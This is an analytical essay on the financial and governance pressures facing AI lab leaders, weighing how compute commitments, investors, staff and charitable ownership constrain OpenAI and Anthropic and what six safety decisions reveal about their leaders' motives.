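Amodei may well be sincere in saying Anthropic would stop if nobody could build AI safely, but the company would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computers. A frontier lab needs chips, researchers and capital whatever its leader wants, and most of the people who supply them expect a return. If those people decide how fast the lab moves, it hardly matters whether the leader cares about money, control or being remembered.

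### From computing contracts to release dates

Data centres take years to build, so a lab must order computing power long before it knows how much it can sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

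Many of these contracts oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of them as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can end its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches them. A lab that rents computers by the month can save the rent by pausing its training, but Anthropic would save very little because its obligations for the coming year average almost $6 billion a month. Its safety researchers could, however, use the idle chips during a pause at no extra cost.

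About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, less than a sixth of its obligations for the coming year. The company wrote in its filing that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

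Anthropic needs competitive models to keep those customers. Its revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, based on the quarterly figures in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when revenue reached $17.0 billion. Mowshowitz links the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'.

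Ordering too little computing power is also expensive. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead. This spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations were the main reasons a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss in the third. A cautious leader therefore can't escape the pressure just by signing smaller contracts, because the company may then have to pay more for the same capacity or turn customers away.

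A lab that falls behind also struggles to keep its staff. Fore reports that OpenAI's stock pay was about 46% of its revenue, and links this to rivals' attempts to hire its researchers. If the share price halved, the average yearly grant of $1.5 million would be worth $750,000, and a rival with a rising share price could offer more. Each departure would make the next good model harder to build, which would reduce revenue further.

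Investors can also refuse to provide more money. According to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion. It therefore has to keep raising capital. If investors lose confidence in a leader, directors may replace that leader to win them back. The threat of replacement is weak at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the general vote, but investors there can still sell their shares and staff can still leave.

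### How much room the contracts leave

Anthropic's commitments leave it some room for caution. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand in October, enough to cover the coming year's obligations with $60 billion left over. If revenue then stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion, bringing the total to $419 billion. That would be about $32 billion short of its $451.6 billion in commitments, before paying any salaries. The November listing brought in more money, so Anthropic could probably survive several years of slow growth, though it could not survive a collapse in sales.

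A single delay costs a lab far less than falling behind for good. If delaying a model by a month cost Anthropic a tenth of one quarter's revenue, it would lose $1.7 billion, or about 2% of what it owes for the year. The company could afford that, and it might recover some of the money when it released the model. If its models were a year behind its rivals', most customers could leave. Computing contracts therefore limit how slowly a lab can move over several years much more than how long it can test one model.

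Leaders also choose how much to order. EconoTimes reports that Amodei, speaking in December 2025, said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. That would leave roughly a one-in-ten chance of a worse outcome. If Anthropic still follows this rule, it has some room to slow down. But its commitments have grown enormously, and outsiders can't check the forecasts behind them.

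OpenAI is relying on more outside money. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July 2026 company presentation that the Financial Times obtained. OpenAI expected about $856 billion of computing and infrastructure spending between 2026 and 2030, and expected to use $278 billion more cash than it generated. Partners are financing much of the building, which reduces OpenAI's own bill but also gives more companies a reason to want OpenAI to grow.

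Oracle is the clearest example, since AIStockWire attributes all of its roughly $300 billion in AI computing contracts to OpenAI. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the $70 billion that investors had been discussing. Oracle's shares fell 6% that day and those of CoreWeave, another computing supplier, fell 8%, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The $20 billion gap arose largely because investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure to include sales through cloud partners, which Anthropic counts and OpenAI doesn't. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

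This dependence gives Altman some bargaining power. Oracle has insisted that its OpenAI contract is fully funded after a $20 billion fundraising (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). If OpenAI wanted to slow down and asked for easier terms, Oracle would have a strong reason to agree, because a default by its largest AI customer would hurt Oracle too.

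### The five days without Altman

Staff and investors used their power most openly in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Sutskever had a stake in OpenAI, but the other three had no equity, and Altman had only his small indirect interest.

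OpenAI's investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision minutes before the public did. But it supplied the computers OpenAI ran on, had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, and could afford to hire the staff. By Monday morning, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there.

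More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers.

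The directors had full legal authority over the company, but they couldn't make anyone work for Altman's replacement, and they could enforce his dismissal for less than five days. If nearly all the researchers had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly anyone to run its models.

It is less clear that investors and staff overruled a decision about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and OpenAI, summarizing the findings in March 2024, attributed the dispute to a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. But two months later, Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it very hard for directors to know how well those processes worked. If she is right, the directors were trying to protect their ability to oversee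 safety, even though no particular model was in dispute.

### Why the staff backed him

Many employees had a large sum at stake that week. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and bringing him back was the surest way to save it. For an employee hoping to sell $2 million of shares, a one-in-four chance that the sale would fall through cut the expected proceeds by $500,000.

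Employees who signed the letter also risked much less than if they had resigned with nowhere to go, because Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs that would match their pay. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of devotion to Altman than they first appear.

Brockman resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. If he held about the same fraction of the company then as he does now, his stake was worth roughly $3 billion at the price investors had been about to pay. Resigning made it more likely that OpenAI would collapse and that he would lose most of that money. Loyalty therefore probably explains his decision better than money does, although he may have expected his resignation to help bring Altman back.

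Altman had given some of his own equity interests to early employees, so they had both a reason to be grateful to him and a financial reason to protect OpenAI's value. This makes their loyalty harder to separate from their financial interest.

The staff also had non-financial reasons to distrust the board. The directors gave almost no explanation, and the letter accused them of lacking "competence, judgment and care". It also said the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That could be a defensible reading of a charity's duty if the company had become dangerous. But the directors had not told the staff of any such danger, so even employees who cared only about the mission could reasonably object.

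In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, which the staff had not seen. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also said that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced, and that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

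Some may have signed out of fear. Toner has said that people inside the company heard they had only two choices, Altman's immediate return or OpenAI's destruction, and that some were afraid of what he might do if they opposed him. She was defending her own decision, but such pressure could easily inflate the number of signatures on a public letter.

Nobody has published a comparison of employees who had a lot of equity with those who had little, which would help to separate these motives. If the newest staff, who had the least to sell, signed as readily as everyone else, money would explain less. More than 90% of staff signed, so probably no single motive explains the result. The board's silence made it easy for staff to side with Altman, whatever their motives. If the board had shown them the evidence in the memo, it might have kept enough of their support to survive, even with the same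 amount of money at stake.

### When a charity owns the shares

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had a claim on the company's future profits, but it came after the investors' capped returns and might have been worth nothing for many years. The 2025 restructuring replaced that claim with shares. EconoTimes reports that at the end of that year the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in equity and the rest in rights to more shares. If a delay took 1% off OpenAI's value, the foundation's equity alone would lose $1.4 billion, about 34 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025.

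The foundation's outside directors can therefore care about the share price even if they own no shares. They are in a similar position to an Anthropic cofounder who has pledged shares and wants the money to do good. A director who hopes to fund medical research may see a safety delay as taking money from patients. If the directors let OpenAI collapse, they would now also destroy nearly all the foundation's wealth, so they would find it much harder to act as Toner and her colleagues did.

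The foundation's rights to more shares may give it another reason to favour growth. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the foundation would receive further equity if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. If these are the rights in the tax filing, they reward a risky plan more than a safe one, because they pay nothing for merely steady growth and add nothing to the foundation's losses in a disaster. But they also give the foundation a reason to care about the company's value around 2040, whereas an employee may want to sell much sooner.

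The law gives the directors some protection from this conflict. The foundation's purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, not to maximize its endowment. One condition of the Delaware attorney general's agreement not to oppose the restructuring was that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This rule gives a director a good answer to an investor who complains about a delay, but it can't stop the director from privately thinking about the grants that the delay would cost.

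Companies owned by charitable foundations don't generally chase quick profits. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. This is encouraging for a foundation that wants to protect safety research with a distant payoff. But many Danish foundations own established businesses that can fund themselves, whereas OpenAI needs hundreds of billions of dollars from people who expect a return.

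The OpenAI Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling some of its shares and buying other investments. It could keep control of the company, because its right to appoint and remove directors is separate from its shares. If it moved half of its equity into other investments, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $0.7 billion instead of $1.4 billion. But the sale would have the same drawbacks as an early sale by Anthropic's cofounders.

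### How much a leader can still decide

This pressure leaves leaders some discretion, and research on ordinary companies gives a rough idea of how much. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 top managers who had worked for more than one large US company, in a sample of about 600 firms. A manager who buys many companies in one job and does so again in the next probably has a taste for acquisitions. The study first measured how well the firm, the year and changing business conditions explained each corporate policy, such as acquisitions, then added each manager's identity and checked how much the explanation improved.

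| Policy | Variation explained without managers | With managers |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | About 91% | About 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | About 25% | About 36% |

The firm and its circumstances explained nearly all the variation in investment, but managers accounted for more than half of the small remainder. Managers made a larger absolute difference to acquisitions, which companies make less regularly. An annual research budget is more like investment, while a safety delay is more like an acquisition because it is an occasional decision that goes to the chief executive.

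These figures may overstate managers' influence. A board that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for expanding, in which case the manager's record predicts the policy without causing it. In *Managers With and Without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce assigned managers' career histories to firms at random, and the statistical test still found apparently significant effects of individual managers. They also found that company policies changed no more than usual after chief executives left for reasons such as death or illness, but changed unusually often after boards forced a chief executive out. This suggests that managers change policy mainly when a board chooses them to do so.

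Evidence from Denmark suggests that individual leaders matter more. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon compared the same companies when their chief executives were in hospital and when they were at work. They report that these absences affected profitability and investment, particularly at growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff. Frontier labs fit both descriptions. But although the effects of losing a chief executive for several weeks show that the person was useful, they don't show that the person could have pursued a plan the company's investors opposed.

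None of this research measures safety. Lab founders also differ from hired managers because they chose their companies' purpose and many of the first employees. Amodei, for example, didn't have to persuade an existing board to care about AI risk. Founders may have more influence than the managers Bertrand and Schoar studied, at least until outside commitments grow large enough to limit them.

Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Dina reports that he also thinks the mission and strong returns are compatible, and that patient investors would be happy over time. The significance of his statement depends on how much slower he means. Stan reports that the July presentation projected revenue rising from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, which is about 77% a year. The table shows how much revenue OpenAI would give up if it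 grew from the same starting point at a slower, constant rate.

| Yearly growth | Revenue in 2030 | Total revenue, 2026 to 2030 | Shortfall against the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $350 billion | $760 billion | None |
| 70% | $301 billion | $679 billion | $81 billion |
| 60% | $236 billion | $569 billion | $191 billion |
| 50% | $182 billion | $475 billion | $285 billion |

Growth of 50% a year, which would be very fast for almost any other large company, could roughly double the $278 billion OpenAI already expects to need, unless it also cut its spending. Some costs would fall automatically, since serving fewer customers takes fewer computers, but payments under fixed contracts would not.

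If Altman means to accept slower growth, he has a good reason to order less computing power now. OpenAI had been planning for more. In February it gave investors a computing target of about $600 billion by 2030, and by July the figure was $856 billion. Both figures predate the interview, and Stan cautions that the later one may include infrastructure that the earlier one left out. The size of OpenAI's future contracts will be better evidence of how much growth Altman is willing to give up.

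## What leaders' safety decisions show about their motives

Investors and suppliers limit what a lab leader can do, but leaders still decide whether to keep a promise, turn away a customer or delay training a model. Each motive would lead to a different pattern in those decisions.

| Motive | Predicts caution when | Predicts haste when |
|---|---|---|
| Short pay horizon | An accident could lower the share price before the leader can sell | Safety would cost money or delay a product before the leader can sell |
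| Control | The leader keeps their position and their say over the technology | Waiting would let a rival pass, or let outsiders take over the decision |
| Legacy and recognition | The public would see the harm and blame the leader | Another lab might get there first |
| Belief that one's own lab should build AI | A principle is at stake, even an expensive one | A distrusted rival is close |

For each decision, it helps to ask what the leader gave up, who gained, and which motives would have led to the same choice. Even an admirable decision doesn't help distinguish the four motives if all of them would have led to it. Altman has no OpenAI shares to sell, so the pay horizon hardly applies to him, and his decisions are mostly evidence about the other three motives.

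### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, and gave the new team four years to solve the problem. OpenAI set no yearly schedule, so nobody could say how much computing power the team should have received by any given month.

Making the promise required no immediate sacrifice and brought some immediate benefits. The announcement included an invitation for researchers to apply for jobs, and it came about two weeks before the White House published voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI.

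In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to getting a fifth. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then both of the team's heads, Leike and Sutskever, had resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its planned four years and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

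Keeping the promise would soon have taken only a small share of OpenAI's computing capacity. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that its capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, which was about 7% of the total in 2024 and 2% in 2025.

Altman's pay can't explain why OpenAI failed to give its safety team the chips it had promised, but a wish to win could. ChatGPT had made chips scarce, and any chip the safety team used could not serve customers or train the next model. A leader who believed OpenAI had to stay ahead of Google would have made the same choice. The struggle for control may also have contributed, because Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman four months after the promise, and his team then lost its advocate on the board. No published record shows which of these mattered.

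Altman may well have meant the promise when OpenAI made it and changed his mind as demand grew. Still, the episode shows that safety research can get too few resources even when the chief executive gains nothing directly from a higher share price.

### Staying private in 2026

Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not list that year because safety and alignment should come first. He had expressed reluctance before giving that reason. When a podcast host asked him in December 2025 whether he was excited to run a public company, he answered "0%", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO*. OpenAI still filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026. It said then that it might wait because some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". The statement, as Rogelberg quotes it, did not mention safety.

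Waiting to list had a financial cost for OpenAI, which expects to use $278 billion more cash than it generates by 2030. A listing could have supplied a good part of that. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed in November, the largest listing on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Private investors may still provide the money OpenAI needs, but probably on terms that give them more influence.

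Altman gained some freedom in return, because he doesn't have to explain quarterly results to the public or defend a prospectus. The State of AI, a publication about the industry, points out that the risk factors in a prospectus are a legal statement of what management believes could go wrong. A chief executive can speak much more loosely in an interview. A leader who values control would like this freedom, whatever he thought about safety.

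Altman's account of OpenAI's governance also weakens his safety argument. He told Vanity Fair that the nonprofit would still govern a listed OpenAI and that the mission would take priority over returns if the two conflicted, Dina reports. If so, a listing should not threaten safety very much. Altman could reply that legal control doesn't protect a company from pressure by employees who see their savings fall every day, and that holding back a model is easier without a daily share price. That's reasonable, but it would be more convincing if he named a safety measure that a listed OpenAI could not have taken.

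### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web. OpenAI gives up nothing under the proposal until other labs accept it and a limit stops OpenAI from building something it would otherwise build.

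Anthropic had published a similarly conditional suggestion in June, days after filing confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the company said the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement.

A lab leader may have selfish reasons to propose joint limits. A lab that is ahead gains from a rule that stops others from passing it, and companies that write their own limits may persuade governments not to write stricter ones. But a sincere leader in a race would also propose joint limits, because slowing down alone could let someone less careful take the lead. The offer is therefore not evidence of either motive.

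Altman and Brockman made the proposal together, which is slightly more informative. A limit that took 10% off OpenAI's value would cost Brockman about $3 billion, while Altman would lose almost nothing from his indirect interest. Brockman's shares did not stop him from endorsing limits in public. But he may expect that no limit will ever hold OpenAI back, so it would be more useful to know how each man argued over the level of an actual limit.

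### Anthropic's refusal of unrestricted military use

Anthropic won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Claude became the first frontier model that the government authorised for its classified networks, according to an analysis from Fudan University. But Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

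The label mattered much more than the lost contract because it could push defence contractors to drop Claude too. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. He had a reason to give a high figure. Anthropic's revenue then rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, which more than offset any loss. But in February, Amodei could not have counted on that growth.

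Anthropic's relations with the government also remained poor. In June the government ordered the company to suspend two newly released models over national security concerns. Rogelberg describes the order as the latest in a series of tensions, though it may have had nothing to do with the refusal.

The refusal won Anthropic a good deal of admiration. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend, and some OpenAI and Google employees publicly backed Anthropic's position. The refusal can therefore look like clever marketing. The Fudan analysis similarly describes the two restrictions as part of a "carefully constructed protective layer" around Anthropic's close ties with the military.

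A company that only wanted publicity had much safer ways to get it than provoking its own government. Anthropic also told investors in its October filing that its views on safety could hurt the business, warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, so the warning does not show how large the danger was, but this risk had already materialised once.

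The refusal is evidence against a short pay horizon, because giving in would have protected Anthropic's sales during the year it went public, and the harm from surveillance or autonomous weapons might have taken years to come out. The other three motives all predict a refusal. Someone who wants control would care about the dispute because it was about who decides what Claude may do. Someone concerned with legacy would not want Claude remembered as a tool for spying on Americans. Amodei may simply have thought these uses were wrong.

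Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement included the same two prohibitions, and he later admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Altman, who had no direct equity in OpenAI, signed, while the leader who refused had billions of dollars at stake. This is the opposite of what one would expect if shareholdings decided such questions, though it is only one pair of decisions, and the Pentagon may have offered OpenAI better terms.

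### The pause promise that Anthropic dropped

Two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic withdrew one of its best-known safety promises. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how version 3.0 replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

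Jared Kaplan told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that nobody becomes safer when one company pauses and the rest carry on. The race model partly supports him, since binding one lab to total safety did little good while two others kept racing. Even Tech Trenches, a strong critic of the change, accepts this argument.

Anthropic did not completely abandon the idea of delay. According to Time, it would still hold back if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. They would be making that judgment about their own company. Under the current policy, Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*.

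Under the policy, if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' models already create much of the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This is a sensible check, because a leader who wants to hurry will often find that argument attractive. Outsiders have a harder time making sure that Anthropic respects the trust's powers. Sharma notes that to enforce the trust agreement in court, shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case.

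Sharma also suggests that companies calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. If each month of delay cost Anthropic a tenth of a quarter's revenue, as in the earlier example, 90 days would cost about $5 billion. Anthropic had enough cash for one such pause, so a lack of money is not a good reason for refusing to promise one. Kaplan gives a stronger reason, which is that the pause might achieve little.

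Dropping the promise fits three of the motives. It removed the risk that Anthropic would have to stop work in the year of its listing, which suits a leader who hopes to sell shares. It protected the company's position, which suits a leader who wants control. It also let Anthropic keep up with rivals it considers less careful. A leader concerned about legacy would have had at least a weak reason to keep the promise, because breaking a famous promise in public is embarrassing.

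In the same week, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development and defended another commitment by refusing the Pentagon. The refusal put revenue at risk but did not slow the development of Claude, whereas a pause would have. Anthropic's leaders were willing to risk money but not to promise to give up their place in the AI race, which suggests that they valued that place more than the money. They may want it for its own sake or because they think the world is safer when Anthropic has it.

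### The six-week training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the files someone would need to steal to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

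Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models. The wait is an experiment, meant as a first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve itself.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier, which supports his view.

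But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI may develop, think the delay will make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
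| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

A six-week delay has such a small effect in their model because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas with existing models, so the run that starts in January should use better methods than the one planned for November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and all these estimates are very uncertain.

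The two assessments are compatible because Amodei was describing what Anthropic gives up in the race, while Lifland was estimating how much time the world gains. What Anthropic gives up matters more for judging Amodei's motives. The small effect on dangerous capabilities would count against him if slowing them had been the main purpose, but he said the purpose was better security and alignment, and the staff doing that work get the full six weeks.

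The delay put more of Anthropic's lead at risk than of Amodei's own fortune, and its cost to him was probably modest. If a month's delay costs Anthropic $1.7 billion, six weeks costs about $2.5 billion, and a cofounder with 1.4% of the company bears about $35 million of that. This is very little to someone with $20 billion, so an ordinary concern for safety would have been enough to outweigh it.

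Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. Each cofounder's 240 million shares gained about $3.5 billion on paper. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the shares had been volatile, dipping below the $83 listing price the week before. One day's rise is therefore weak evidence that investors liked the delay. If they did, they may have expected better security to prevent an expensive accident, or taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. Amodei could not have known how they would react.

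### Why the delay came after the listing

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November and announced the delay twelve days later. Karpf had already complained in September that Amodei was very worried about AI, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Someone who wanted to sell shares at a high price might well wait until after the sale to announce bad news.

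Amodei wrote that Anthropic had made the decision "recently", which could mean before or after the pricing. If it was before, people who bought shares at $83 might reasonably have wanted to know. Sharma reports that the October filing told investors that safety assessments could lead the company to delay or withhold models, but a general warning is less useful than news of an actual delay. If that news would have deterred buyers, selling shareholders, who may have included the cofounders, gained from Anthropic not disclosing it. However, anyone who sold at $83 missed a 28% rise by the end of the month.

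The order also has an innocent explanation. A lab that expects to slow down must still pay for its computers, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion. Listing first made a long delay easier to survive. This explanation is more convincing for a delay of a year than for one of six weeks, which Anthropic could have afforded anyway.

The cofounders' lock-up starts to lift around mid-May 2027. If Anthropic had planned to release the new model in mid-April, a six-week delay would move the release to the end of May, after the cofounders could first sell. A cofounder who wanted to sell in May would have preferred the earlier date, so that the new model could raise the share price first. The delay is therefore slight evidence against a short pay horizon, though Anthropic has not published the release date it originally planned.

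### Does caution pay?

Anthropic has other possible reasons to slow down. Bloomberg reports that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", which means advertising its products by calling them dangerous. The State of AI says that warnings about extinction have required little sacrifice from Anthropic and have helped it stand out from other labs. The delay also makes Amodei a more persuasive advocate for the laws he wants, which might burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic.

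Recruitment may matter most. According to The State of AI, a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and said the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep moving. If a delay persuades even a few leading researchers to join or stay, the company could gain more than it loses by delaying.

Amodei largely agrees that caution brings such benefits. In his November essay, he writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has hired came because of one of its responsible practices, and his plan for improving other labs depends on this. Critics and admirers can therefore accept the same facts about recruitment. They disagree about whether Anthropic would still be careful if caution attracted no recruits, and a popular decision like the training delay can't settle that.

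The critics have a point about the length of the waiting period. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. A company trying to hold back its competitors might ask for a strict law and do little until it passed. But the law would bind Anthropic too, and someone who feared losing to a less careful rival would also wait to do more until everyone had to. Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse him of hype and of seeking rules that favour his company. He replied in his September essay that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit".

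He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who is less impressed, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions in ways that are hard to see. The dropped pause promise and the training delay, nine months apart, support that description.

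In one respect, the delay is better evidence than most of Anthropic's earlier statements, because it went further than the company had seemed willing to go. In October, Mowshowitz read the filing as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. A month later, it delayed a model without waiting for other labs. Either its leaders had become more cautious, or the filing had understated the company's willingness to slow down alone. Both would suggest that they are sincere, although six weeks is a small test.

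After earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A leader can announce a delay when it is convenient and skip the next one. A rule set in advance for when a lab must wait would reveal more about the leader's motives, because the leader would sometimes have to follow it at a bad moment.

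Less visible safety measures may reveal more about leaders' motives. One reader of Amodei's essay, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. Moving them is a sacrifice because researchers are scarce, and it brings less publicity than a delay because most customers would never notice. Outsiders could judge the sacrifice much better if Anthropic published how many people moved and how long they stayed in safety work.

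### Where the motives overlap

The table compares all six decisions with the predictions at the start of this section. For OpenAI, the pay column refers to Altman.

| Decision | Short pay horizon | Control | Legacy | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fails to deliver the promised computing power | No shares to sell | Fits | Mixed | Fits |
| OpenAI stays private in 2026 | No shares to sell | Fits | Fits | Fits |
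| OpenAI proposes shared limits | No shares to sell | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic refuses unrestricted military use | Counts against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise | Fits | Fits | Counts slightly against | Fits |
| Anthropic delays training | Counts slightly against | Fits if its position is secure | Fits | Fits |

Control and belief each fit every decision, but this is weak evidence for either motive because both can predict caution or haste, depending on how close the leader thinks a rival is. The short pay horizon makes more definite predictions about Anthropic, and only one of the three decisions matches them. That is some evidence against it, though three decisions by one company are a small sample, and longer-term financial motives could still matter.

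To tell whether a leader is motivated by control or by belief, one would need a decision in which the leader could make AI safer only by giving power to someone else. Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators comes close. A founder who wanted control for its own sake would dislike having outsiders inspect the company with an employee's access, but Amodei volunteered for it. So far, though, the founders have been less ready to let others overrule them. The evaluators can't stop a release, and in the same autumn the founders gave themselves 50.1% of the general vote.

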